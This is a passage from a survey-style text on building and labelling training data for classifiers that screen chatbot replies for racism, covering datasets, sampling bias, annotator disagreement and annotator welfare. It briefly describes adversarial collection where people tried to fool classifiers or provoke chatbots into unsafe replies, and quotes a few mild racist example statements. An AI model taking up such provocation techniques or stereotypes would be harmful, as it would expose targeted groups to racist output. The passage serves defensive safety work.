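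Two sets, DynaHate and ToxiGen, consist of text written specifically for them. People wrote most of DynaHate (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) to fool a classifier, and a language model wrote ToxiGen (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022). Some of the newest sets relabel older text. *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025) uses tweets that other researchers had already marked as implicitly abusive. *Mapping Multiclass-Targeted Hate Speech in Online Discourse* (Kaddoura and Al-Kohlani, 2026) gives 5,455 texts from a 2019 set separate labels for racial, ethnic, religious and xenophobic hate.

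| Set | Source | Size | Labels | Share positive | How the makers found the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 16,914 | Racist, sexist, neither | 12% racist | 17 search terms, some prolific users |
| Davidson and colleagues | Twitter | 24,802 | Hate speech, offensive, neither | 5% hate speech | List of hate terms |
| Founta and colleagues | Twitter | 80,000 | Hateful, abusive, spam, normal | 7.5% hateful | 70,000 at random, 10,000 chosen for abusive wording |
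| Sap and colleagues, Social Bias Frames | Reddit, Twitter, hate sites | 44,671 | Offensiveness, intent, target, implied stereotype | 44.8% offensive | Joke forums, microaggressions, hate sites, older sets |
| Mathew and colleagues, HateXplain | Twitter, Gab | 20,148 | Hate speech, offensive, normal; target | 29% hate speech | List of hate terms |
| Kennedy and colleagues, Measuring Hate Speech | YouTube, Twitter, Reddit | 50,070 | Ten questions, combined into a score | No fixed cut-off | Groups formed by predicted hatefulness |
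| DynaHate | Written by annotators | About 40,000 | Hateful or not; type, target | 54% hateful | Attempts to fool a classifier |
| ToxiGen | Generated by GPT-3 | About 274,000 | Toxic or benign | About half toxic | Prompts about 13 minority groups |
| Parent and colleagues | Twitter | About 800 | Abuse of an identity group or not | 50% | Tweets already labelled implicitly abusive |

### Sampling without teaching the search terms

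The share of positive examples in these datasets mostly depends on how hard the makers looked for them. Founta and colleagues found that about 4% of tweets in a random sample were abusive or hateful. Among tweets with a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word, the share was almost half. Because annotators must be paid, most researchers search for likely positives before labelling. Of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 73 used keywords.

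A classifier trained on posts found by keyword search also learns the keywords. In HateXplain, three words (two slurs and "moslems") appear in 30% of the hateful posts. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) audited six datasets. In one of them, Waseem and Hovy's, the search terms had brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators. A classifier trained on that set flagged 70% of 500 random tweets containing "football" or "sport", though no more than 5% of the 500 were abusive. Deleting the 17 search terms from the set lowered F1 on the set itself from 0.80 to 0.76, so part of the classifier's score had depended on those terms.

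Random sampling of social media is expensive, and the abuse it finds is mostly crude, while a chatbot's developer needs examples of politely worded abuse. About three-quarters of the abusive posts in Founta's nearly random sample contain an openly abusive word, compared with 44% in Waseem and Hovy's set.

Kennedy and colleagues dealt with this better than most. They estimated how likely each comment was to mention an identity group and how hateful it was, then sorted the comments into five groups. They took many comments from the groups likely to contain hate speech or counterspeech and few from the rest, but gave every comment some chance of selection. Anyone who knows those chances can undo the distortion. If πᵢ is the probability of selecting text i, and yᵢ is 1 for a hateful text and 0 otherwise, then

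estimated number of hateful texts = Σ yᵢ ÷ πᵢ

Suppose a chatbot has written a million replies, and a draft classifier scores 20,000 of them above 0.3. Annotators label 2,000 of these and find 700 racist replies. They also label 3,000 of the other 980,000 and find nine. Scaled up, these counts suggest 7,000 racist replies above the threshold and 2,940 below it, or about 1% of all replies. By labelling 5,000 replies, the developer has found 709 racist ones, where a purely random sample of the same size would have yielded about 50. The developer can also estimate that the draft classifier misses about 30% of racist replies at that threshold. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only nine replies. If the annotators had found five or fourteen instead, it would have been 19% or 40%.

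### Many authors, kept apart

Nine users wrote the 1,972 racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account had written 99% of them. A classifier can do well on this dataset by recognising one person's style and favourite subject, Islam. In Waseem and Hovy's experiment, the letter sequences that best predicted racism were fragments of ordinary words such as "Islam" and "Muslim", and none came from a slur.

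*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* reports that a program that could only recognise the most prolific racist account and the most prolific sexist one would reach an F1 of 0.87 on the dataset. When the researchers retrained two published methods with no tweet author appearing in both the training and test sets, F1 for hateful tweets (racist and sexist together) fell from roughly 0.7 to 0.24 for one method and 0.07 for the other.

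They then built a more varied set by allowing each author at most 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's collection. This left 7,006 tweets, about half the original number. On a separate test set about immigrants and women, F1 for the hateful class rose from 0.21 to 0.53 with one method and from 0.22 to 0.62 with the other. But about 42% of the test tweets were hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have scored 0.59. Averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, F1 rose only from about 0.47 to 0.52 and 0.54. The extra authors probably helped, but the retrained classifiers also flagged far more harmless tweets.

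Copying rare examples before splitting the data can cause a similar leak. One of the two published methods tripled the hateful tweets before the split, which gave each tweet a 38% chance of appearing in both the training and the test set. The method's reported F1 for racist tweets was about 0.95, but it dropped to 0.75 when the copying was done after the split.

All of a chatbot's replies have the same author, but replies to similar prompts can be especially alike. If a tester sends 500 variations on one request for an ethnic joke, the replies will share phrases and structure, and a random split will put some in the training set and others in the test set. The developer should therefore keep all replies from one user, one conversation or one prompt template in the same set. The same applies to machine-generated examples from one set of instructions.

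### Harmless talk about race

Warner and Hirschberg's classifier for antisemitic text flagged a harmless question that contained the word "jews", and their data explain why. Wiegand and colleagues counted 256 mentions of "Jew" in that set. Almost 80% of them were in abusive texts, although only 14.3% of all the texts were abusive. In another set, common Arabic first names were strongly linked to abuse. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures such links:

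PMI = log₂ [P(abusive | word) ÷ P(abusive)]

The value is zero if texts containing the word are abusive as often as texts in general. Here it is log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.143), or about 2.5. To reduce it to zero, a developer would have to add about 2,000 harmless texts mentioning Jews to a set of 3,438 texts. The value may not need to reach zero, but adding a few dozen harmless texts would barely lower it.

Wiegand and colleagues recommend listing the words with the highest PMI, picking those that are not abusive in themselves, and adding randomly chosen posts that contain them. This would work well for "football". It would also help with the problem that Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh described in *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2021). They ran existing hate speech classifiers on comments from YouTube chess channels, where people write about white attacking black, and published 1,000 harmless comments that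 the classifiers had flagged.

Random social media posts are less useful for teaching a classifier to allow history lessons, rebuttals and advice to victims of racism, because they contain little careful writing of that sort. In 2018, Schlesinger and colleagues called for databases of race-talk that would supply such material. They wanted conversations about history, with children about what it means to be a person of colour in America, with white adults about whiteness, and with people about racist remarks they had made. They also wanted more than one language, and cultural references beyond the white mainstream. Microsoft's chatbot Zo recognised plenty of white, male electronica bands but had trouble with the names of many Black hip-hop artists.

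Schlesinger and colleagues were discussing text for teaching chatbots to talk, but a classifier needs much the same text, with most of it labelled "not racist". They argued that building such databases takes money and labour rather than new technology, that the workers who do it deserve proper credit and pay, and that automatic collection would reproduce the biases of ordinary talk. None of the sets in the table is the kind of database they called for, though Kennedy's comes closest because it deliberately oversamples likely counterspeech.

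Hard negatives also need more careful labelling than insults do. One user in Davidson's dataset asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name Redskins, and annotators labelled the tweet as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues suspected that the annotators had skimmed it and reacted to the slur. A classifier trained on such labels will learn to flag objections to racism.

### Targets, languages and written criteria

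Classifiers do best on the kinds of racism that are common in their training data. Davidson and colleagues' classifier recognised anti-Black racism well but misclassified a tweet calling for Chinatown to be bulldozed. HateXplain's annotators could mark Indigenous people as a target, but the researchers kept only the ten groups that appeared in at least 100 posts, and Indigenous people were not among them. Parent and colleagues tested classifiers trained on abuse of Jews, Muslims, women and gay people. The best reached an F1 of 0.65 on new tweets about those groups and 0.57 on tweets about other groups.

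English is by far the most common language in the survey by Wang and colleagues, and it appears even in the datasets that mix languages within a text. A developer cannot rely on translating these datasets, because insults are local, like "longo" in Ecuador. For each language a chatbot uses, the developer needs examples from people who know how racism is expressed where that language is spoken.

The labels should identify the target of each racist text and the kind of racism, even if the finished classifier will only output yes or no. Kaddoura and Al-Kohlani had to have several annotators relabel old texts because the original labels lacked this detail. Annotators also need written criteria, which 23 of the 135 surveyed datasets do not report. Waseem and Hovy list eleven criteria, including the use of a slur, negative stereotyping of a minority and defence of xenophobia. Their wording excludes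 flattering stereotypes, which would need a separate criterion.

Merging old datasets does not correct their labelling errors. In *Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (2026), Keehnen, Kumova Metin and colleagues checked 600 texts from MetaHate, which merges 36 English datasets, and judged 76 (12.7%) mislabelled. A classifier trained on MetaHate had a macro-F1 of 0.855 on held-out MetaHate texts. On Bluesky posts about the 2024 European football championship, it caught two of the five posts the researchers had found hateful and wrongly flagged 131 others. Five posts are too few to measure recall, but the number of false positives is worrying. HateXplain has similar labelling problems. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two reviewers examined 597 test posts on which a classifier had disagreed with the official label, and found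 problems with 335 of them.

### The conversation and the style of writing

Most training sets consist of isolated messages, and Pérez (2023) identifies this lack of context as a limitation of hate speech detection in general. The limitation is serious for chatbots because whether a reply of "yes" is racist depends on the question it answers.

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues collected data of this kind in 2019 for *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*. They asked crowd workers to continue a conversation with a message that was offensive in context but that a classifier would label as safe. Classifiers given the earlier turns did better on these messages than classifiers given only the last message. A later dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, extended the approach to conversations between people and chatbots.

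Adding the user's message to the training data creates a new shortcut, however. If racist questions are always followed by racist replies in the data, the classifier can ignore the reply and judge the user. The set therefore needs all four combinations:

| | Racist reply | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Racist message from the user** | The chatbot agrees that an ethnic group is lazy | The chatbot explains why the claim is false |
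| **Harmless message from the user** | Asked for a short story, the chatbot makes every thief Roma | The chatbot writes an ordinary story |

Rebuttals matter most here, because a classifier that blocks them prevents the chatbot from answering racism at all.

A classifier can also use writing style as a shortcut. In HateXplain, 47% of the posts from Gab, a network popular with white supremacists, are hateful, compared with 8% of the tweets. Anything that distinguishes Gab posts from tweets, even a habit of punctuation, therefore helps to predict the label. The problem would be far worse in a dataset that combined racist tweets with harmless chatbot replies. The classifier could separate the two classes perfectly by checking for complete sentences, and would then label every racist reply with good grammar as harmless. Racist and harmless examples should both include fluent assistant prose,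 with its caveats, headings and bullet points.

Training data with too narrow a range of sentence structures also weakens a classifier. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly abusive language*, argued that existing sets make subtle abuse hard to learn and that researchers should build a separate set for each subtype. One such set contains tweets in which an identity group is the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything they attempt". Parent and colleagues trained three simple classifiers on this set and tested them on their own, more varied set of tweets. F1 fell by between 15 and 21 points, though different annotators had labelled the two sets, which may account for part of the drop. When they moved a fifth of their own set, roughly 160 tweets, into the training data, F1 recovered by 11 to 20 points.

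### Three ways to find rare examples

Once a chatbot is in use, the developer can use the current classifier to select which replies people should label next, a method called active learning. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, by Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), describes such a process. The researchers drew some texts at random from the company's traffic, some from those that scored above a threshold, and some from those on which the classifier was least certain. Annotators labelled the texts, the researchers retrained the classifier, and the cycle was repeated.

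Examples from real conversations have the right style and subject matter. But a classifier that gives flattering stereotypes a score of 0.02 will never select them, and a small random sample will contain hardly any. The developer also needs users' permission to have people read their conversations, and an unreleased chatbot has no conversations to use.

People can fill such gaps by writing examples themselves. For DynaHate, trained annotators tried to write sentences that the classifier would get wrong, and saw at once whether each one had worked. Other annotators checked the labels. The researchers then retrained the classifier and repeated the process over four rounds. About 15,000 of the entries are slightly edited versions of other entries. The edit often reverses the correct label, and then a classifier cannot get both versions right just by spotting a word they share. Vidgen, Thrush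 and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the later rounds were harder to fool and did better on tests they had not been built for.

Having people write these examples is probably the best way to get polite racism and close pairs, but the work is slow and unpleasant. The small number of writers also brings back the author problem. More than half of DynaHate is hateful, so a classifier trained on it needs its scores recalibrated for real traffic.

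Language models can write examples far more cheaply than people can. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues made ToxiGen by giving GPT-3 lists of statements about a minority group, each list either all toxic or all benign, and having it continue them. For part of the dataset, they also used a classifier to steer GPT-3 towards toxic sentences the classifier would miss and benign ones it would wrongly flag. Almost none of the toxic statements contain slurs. They found that further training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers' performance on text written by people.

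Machine-written text is especially useful for training classifiers that screen chatbots, because it is the kind of text they will have to judge. Google relied on it heavily for ShieldGemma. The main risk is wrong labels. In ToxiGen, a statement's label comes from the list used to prompt the generator, and people checked only a small part of the set. Generators also repeat themselves, and the results from Parent and colleagues suggest what happens to a classifier trained on one sentence pattern. A generator will be weakest on stereotypes that it has not learned or that its safety training discourages it from writing. Generators also date quickly. GPT-3 is several generations old, and in HateBench, a 2025 collection of machine-written hate speech, newer models' output was harder to detect.

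### How many examples are enough

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (2022), Röttger, Nozza and colleagues fine-tuned transformers for Arabic, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish on training sets ranging from a handful of texts to about 2,000. A small number of examples in the target language was enough for strong performance, and each further batch helped less than the one before. Training on English data first could replace some of the target-language examples, and it helped most when there were very few of them.

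Dávila Gordillo and colleagues needed only about 1,000 covertly racist tweets, along with a great deal of unlabelled text, to detect covert racism fairly well. In the experiment on prolific authors, 7,006 tweets made a better training set than 14,949. Extra examples add little when they repeat those already in the set. So for one language and one fairly narrow task, a few thousand well-chosen labels will probably give a fine-tuned model most of the performance it can reach.

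These curves measure performance on text similar to the training data, and they flatten when adding more of that data no longer improves the classifier. A developer can draw a separate curve for each kind of text by training on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples and testing each version on the same held-out replies. If recall on slurs has levelled off at 0.95 while recall on flattering stereotypes has passed 0.50 and is still rising, the next thousand labels should go to stereotypes. If a curve is flat and low, more examples of the same sort will not help, and the labels or the criteria may be at fault.

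### A specification for chatbot replies

For an English-language chatbot, a first training set of 10,000 replies could follow the breakdown below. The proportions are a judgement based on the evidence above, since none of these experiments tested such a mix.

| Kind of reply | Number | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Openly racist replies | 500 | Older sets rewritten as replies, machine generation |
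| Politely racist replies, including flattering stereotypes and agreement with a racist question | 2,500 | Active learning, people writing to fool the classifier, machine generation |
| Rebuttals and refusals after racist messages | 2,000 | The chatbot's own replies |
| History, culture, quotation, and advice to victims of racism | 2,500 | The chatbot's own replies, commissioned race-talk |
| Harmless look-alikes, such as chess commentary | 500 | Replies containing words with a high PMI |
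| Randomly chosen replies | 2,000 | Production traffic |

Every reply should come with the preceding turns of its conversation, which annotators should read before they label it. At least 500 replies should each appear in two conversations that call for different labels. For each reply, the developer should record the target group, the kind of racism, the source of the text, the prompt template or generator behind it, and the probability of selection. The data should include at least 100 racist examples and several times as many harmless mentions for each group the classifier is supposed to protect. If the chatbot works in other languages, the data should include perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 more replies in each, written or chosen by people who speak it.

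The test set should come entirely from production traffic, with a known probability of selection for every reply. No user, conversation or prompt template in it should also appear in the training set. Before release there is no production traffic, so the developer will have to use conversations from a trial, then replace them as soon as production conversations are available.

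## What studies of annotators show about the label "racist"

Every dataset in the previous section relies on annotators to decide which texts are racist, and annotators often disagree. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it reflects real differences of opinion. These differences affect whom a developer should recruit, what instructions to give annotators and how to combine their labels.

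### Measuring agreement

The percentage of texts on which annotators agree is a poor measure when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 chatbot replies and each marks 10 as racist, but only 5 replies are marked by both. They agree on 90 replies, the 5 that both marked and the 85 that neither did. Two people who each marked 10 replies at random would still agree on about 82.

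Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had marked 50 replies and still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead of agreement: α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.10. Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200 differ, which is 2 × 20 × 180 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.181. Alpha is therefore 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of annotators, missing labels and ordered scales. Fleiss' kappa, another common measure, also works for more than two annotators.

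Agreement among annotators about hateful and toxic language is usually low. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) collects earlier figures, including an alpha of 0.5 for toxic comments on Wikipedia and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for the toxicity of tweets. Researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached an alpha of only 0.38.

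### What disagreement does to a classifier

Suppose a training set contains many similar jokes about an ethnic group, and annotators have labelled 60% of them racist. If the classifier cannot tell these jokes apart, its lowest possible average cross-entropy loss on them is 0.67, which it reaches by giving each joke a score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags all the jokes, and 40% of those flags count as errors against the test labels.

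Taking a majority vote among three annotators helps only a little when opinion is divided. If 60% of people would call a joke racist, three randomly chosen annotators will produce a majority for "racist" only 65% of the time. With 21 annotators, the figure is about 83%. A classifier that always predicted the population's majority view would still be marked wrong whenever the annotators' majority differed from it.

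In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated the resulting limit for a widely used toxicity task. They used ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. Reported scores reached 0.95. The researchers estimated how often annotators contradict themselves when asked the same question twice, removed the effect of these inconsistencies, and compared predictions with each annotator's stable opinion. On this comparison, even a classifier that predicted every majority label perfectly would score only 0.73.

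That figure limits how many people a classifier can satisfy, but not how well it can apply a written policy, since a person can dislike a policy that the classifier applies correctly. People also disagree about how to apply policies. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum in which expert moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts.

Classifiers err more often on posts that annotators label differently. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. A classifier trained on the majority labels correctly classified 80% of the test posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of the others. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all the annotators found the post harmful and disagreed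 only about whether it was hate speech or merely offensive.

HateXplain's annotators highlighted the words that they thought justified their labels. When one annotator chose "hate speech" and another chose "offensive", the two had highlighted largely the same words in 58% of cases. These pairs had apparently noticed the same things but disagreed about whether they amounted to hate speech. Carelessness also explains some of the disagreement, since other reviewers have found many faulty labels in HateXplain.

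### Who disagrees, and about what

In *Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (2021), Larimore and colleagues analysed ratings of 5,188 tweets by 291 annotators and used a statistical model to sort the tweets' content into 12 topics. White and non-White annotators gave significantly different ratings to tweets dominated by certain racially charged topics. Because the disagreement varied with the tweet's topic and the annotator's race, at least part of it was systematic rather than random.

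Annotators' beliefs may affect their ratings more than their race does. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were anti-Black but contained no slurs, such as one expressing a preference against Black doctors. The table shows how strongly annotators' attitudes correlated with how racist they found these five posts.

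| Annotators' attitude | Correlation with racism rating |
|---|---|
| Denial of racial inequality, or resentment of minorities | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |

Black and White annotators did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts, though Black annotators found them slightly more offensive (3.85 versus 3.59 on a five-point scale). The strongest correlation is partly circular, because people who deny that racial inequality exists will naturally see less racism in a post. It still matters to developers, because a racially balanced group of annotators could produce quite different labels depending on their politics.

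In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post, as in an ordinary labelling project. People who scored high on racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist. Conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more racist. Sap and others had found in 2019 that reminding annotators of a writer's likely dialect reduces dialect errors, but it does not eliminate them.

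Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with toxicity scores from the Perspective service. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with everyone else's. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

The best data on chatbot replies come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Its smaller part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. About 22% were on racial topics. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by race and age group, and had each judge the last reply in every conversation. They then dropped 19 for poor work. Annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a "yes" to any of them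 marked the reply as unsafe, so the overall label covers much more than racism.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these conversations, in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 25 White annotators, 36% called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. A majority vote among the White annotators alone would not have labelled it unsafe. No word in the reply is offensive, so a classifier could learn that it is a problem only from annotators who recognised it as one.

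Few conversations divide people as clearly as this example, which the researchers chose for its contrast. Across the full dataset of 1,340 conversations, race mattered mainly in combination with other characteristics. South Asian and East Asian women, for instance, differed in ways that neither race nor gender alone explained. Some groups were very small, with only ten Indigenous annotators, so findings about them are tentative.

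Kappa and alpha measure how much annotators disagree but not who disagrees with whom, so they cannot detect such patterns. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use a measure of polarisation instead. Suppose 20 annotators rate how racist a reply is from 1 to 5, and the counts for the five ratings are 8, 2, 0, 1 and 9. The peak is 9, at rating 5. If opinion were not polarised, the counts would only fall with distance from that peak, but here they rise again, most sharply from 2 at rating 2 to 8 at rating 1. Dividing this rise of 6 by the peak of 9 gives a polarisation of 0.67.

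Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos test whether race explains some of the polarisation among annotators by checking whether it is much lower within each racial group than among all annotators. They compare the drop with what random groups of the same sizes would produce. In four datasets, including both parts of DICES, race and gender consistently explained some of the polarisation. But the method needs up to 20 annotators per text, and most datasets have three to five. One of the four datasets used 17,280 annotators but only five per comment, which left much of its polarisation unexplained.

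### One guideline or many opinions

A developer who accepts that annotators differ can either record their opinions or ask them all to apply the same rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They argue that most datasets fall between the two, so their labels neither represent a range of opinion nor follow a consistent rule.

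To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not improve agreement. Annotators who received it disagreed about much the same tweets as those who gave personal opinions, so they probably relied on their own views. A developer who gives annotators a one-sentence definition of racism should expect the same result.

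High agreement shows that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, but the guidelines may still be wrong. If the guidelines class flattering stereotypes as harmless, 20 annotators who follow them will all pass the remark about Asian employees. Under prescriptive labelling, whoever writes the guidelines decides what counts as racist, rather than the annotators. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in this, because people can read a written rule and object to it, but they warn that the rule may leave out minority views if marginalised people have no part in writing it.

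In DICES, safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts were in-house staff who write safety guidelines, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd did not know or did not share.

The prescriptive approach is better for a classifier that screens replies, because the developer has to decide what the chatbot may say and should apply that decision consistently. People from the groups the classifier is meant to protect should help write the guidelines. The developer can then collect personal opinions on a few hundred test replies, from about 20 annotators per reply, to learn which groups would object to the results.

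### Combining the labels

Even with good guidelines, annotators will disagree about some replies. In the 135 datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues, dataset creators settled disputes by simple majority in 48, brought in additional annotators in 27, and held meetings to discuss them in eight. In nine, they discarded disputed texts, which makes a dataset look cleaner but removes the cases a classifier most needs to learn. For more than half the datasets, they reported nothing about who the annotators were.

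Majority vote is simple and gives each reply a clear label. It suits prescriptive labelling, where a lone dissenter has probably misread the rule. But the label doesn't record how many annotators agreed, so the classifier is trained on a two-to-one vote as if it were unanimous.

Soft labels record disagreement among annotators. If two of three annotators call a reply racist, the label is 0.67 instead of 1, and training pulls the classifier's score towards 0.67. A chatbot developer could then block replies that score above 0.9 and rewrite those between 0.5 and 0.9. But as Gordon and colleagues point out, somebody must still turn the score into a decision, and some people will disagree with it.

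A third method predicts each annotator's labels separately, usually with one shared language model and a separate classification layer for each person. If the dataset records annotators' race, a developer can then see whether a reply divides them by race. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also models the reasons behind each DICES annotator's judgements and identifies views that a majority vote would suppress. However, many annotators label too few texts for a model to learn their habits.

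Muhumuza and colleagues compared all three methods on HateXplain, using the same underlying language model. The last column gives the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers on posts that some annotators labelled "hate speech" and others "offensive".

| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.801 | 0.579 | 0.710 |
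| Soft labels | 0.802 | 0.577 | 0.648 |
| 106 individual annotators, averaged | 0.826 | 0.545 | 0.495 |

Neither alternative improved accuracy on disputed posts, but both lowered the classifier's confidence scores on its mistakes, so a developer could more easily send doubtful cases to a person. The comparison is somewhat biased against the individual models, because it measures accuracy as agreement with the majority label. Averaging the 106 predictions also discards most of the minority opinion that the method was meant to preserve.

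In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) sort annotators into a few groups by how often each pair agrees, then train the classifier to predict each group's label. This gives the classifier more examples of each opinion and requires no information about the annotators' race or politics. They report better results across 40 datasets in 18 languages than with majority vote or individual models. However, hate speech was only one of their three tasks, alongside sentiment and emotion, and they too scored the results against majority labels.

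*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition for such methods, avoids that problem by scoring predictions against the full spread of labels or against each annotator's own choices. For a developer with a clear guideline and three annotators per reply, soft labels are probably the best default. They require no extra annotation, and the developer can still convert them to majority labels later.

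### Language models as annotators

Language models can label replies much faster than people can. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, used GPT-5-mini to label 16,524 machine-written texts for about $15. To check its labels, they had it relabel the original HateBench collection, which people had already labeled.

GPT-5-mini matched 86.4% of the human labels. For the binary choice between hateful and not hateful, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.73. Röttger and colleagues' annotators reached a similar kappa with detailed guidelines, though on different texts. The model labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 of 0.865 was about the same as that of the best specialised classifier in the original study.

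GPT-5-mini's F1 was lowest for texts about Asian people (0.754) and Black people (0.761), and highest for texts about Christians (0.959). F1 tends to be lower where hateful texts are rarer, but this probably explains only part of the gap. In Becker and colleagues' new collection, the hateful share ranged from about 38% to 53% depending on the group. If error rates were the same for every group, that range would move F1 only from about 0.83 to 0.88. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to be a worse annotator for some of the groups that matter most to a racism classifier.

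The bias towards "hateful" would be worse in real traffic. GPT-5-mini labelled about 18% of HateBench's harmless texts as hateful. If it made errors at the same rates on 10,000 chatbot replies, of which 100 were racist, it would label 92 of the racist replies and almost 1,800 of the others as hateful. The true number of errors should be lower, because HateBench's harmless texts all concern identity groups and most chatbot replies do not, although history lessons and advice to victims of racism do.

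Other results are more favourable to model labels. Becker and colleagues labelled 900 of their new texts by hand, 100 from each of nine models, and GPT-5-mini's labels matched 87.6% of theirs. The labels differed on 36% of texts from OPT, an old model that often writes incoherently, and on none of the 200 from two recent OpenAI models. Model labels may therefore be more reliable for the fluent prose of current chatbots, but this is weak evidence because those two models wrote nothing hateful and more than four in five of their outputs were refusals, so the comparison mainly tested whether GPT-5-mini can recognise a refusal.

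Becker and colleagues also cite research finding that model labels cannot directly replace human ones but can preserve the ranking of competing classifiers. A developer could reasonably use model labels to choose between two versions of a classifier, but should be more careful about using them to estimate how often a chatbot's replies are racist.

Three annotators with different backgrounds may notice different things, whereas one model run three times will mostly repeat its mistakes. A sensible approach is to have a model label everything first, then have people check the replies it labelled racist, the uncertain cases and a random sample of the rest. People should label the entire test set.

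### The cost to the people who label

The training set proposed in the previous section includes 3,000 racist replies, each labeled by three annotators, so people would read racist text 9,000 times. Muhumuza and colleagues want members of the targeted groups to do more of this work, because they may notice what others miss, but acknowledge that repeated exposure to slurs and threats harms these annotators. They ask for fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental health support as a minimum. Few projects report such measures. Nine of the papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers, and eight discussed recruitment, mostly in terms of pay.

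In the best-known case, TIME reported in January 2023 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had hired the outsourcing firm Sama to label text describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, in order to train a classifier to detect it. The workers, in Kenya, took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while the contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50. All four workers TIME interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred. They said they read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though Sama put the number at 70.

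OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers in Kenya had contributed to its tool for detecting toxic content, and said that classifying harmful material was necessary to keep it out of training data. It said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. OpenAI had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty. The workers told TIME that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful, which Sama disputed.

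Language models can take over some of the most unpleasant parts of this work, since they can usually recognise a string of slurs without human help. They are less reliable at recognising polite racism, so people will still have to read a lot of it.

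## Benchmark tests on human-written and machine-written text

A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled texts for comparing classifiers. Researchers run each classifier on texts that were not in its training data, compare its output with the labels, and calculate scores such as F1. The easier test uses held-out texts from the same dataset as the training data. The harder test uses a different dataset, whose makers may have collected texts from another platform, searched for different words and given annotators a different definition of hate. The harder test is more relevant to chatbot developers, because a chatbot's replies differ from tweets at least as much as one set of tweets differs from another.

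### The drop from one dataset to another

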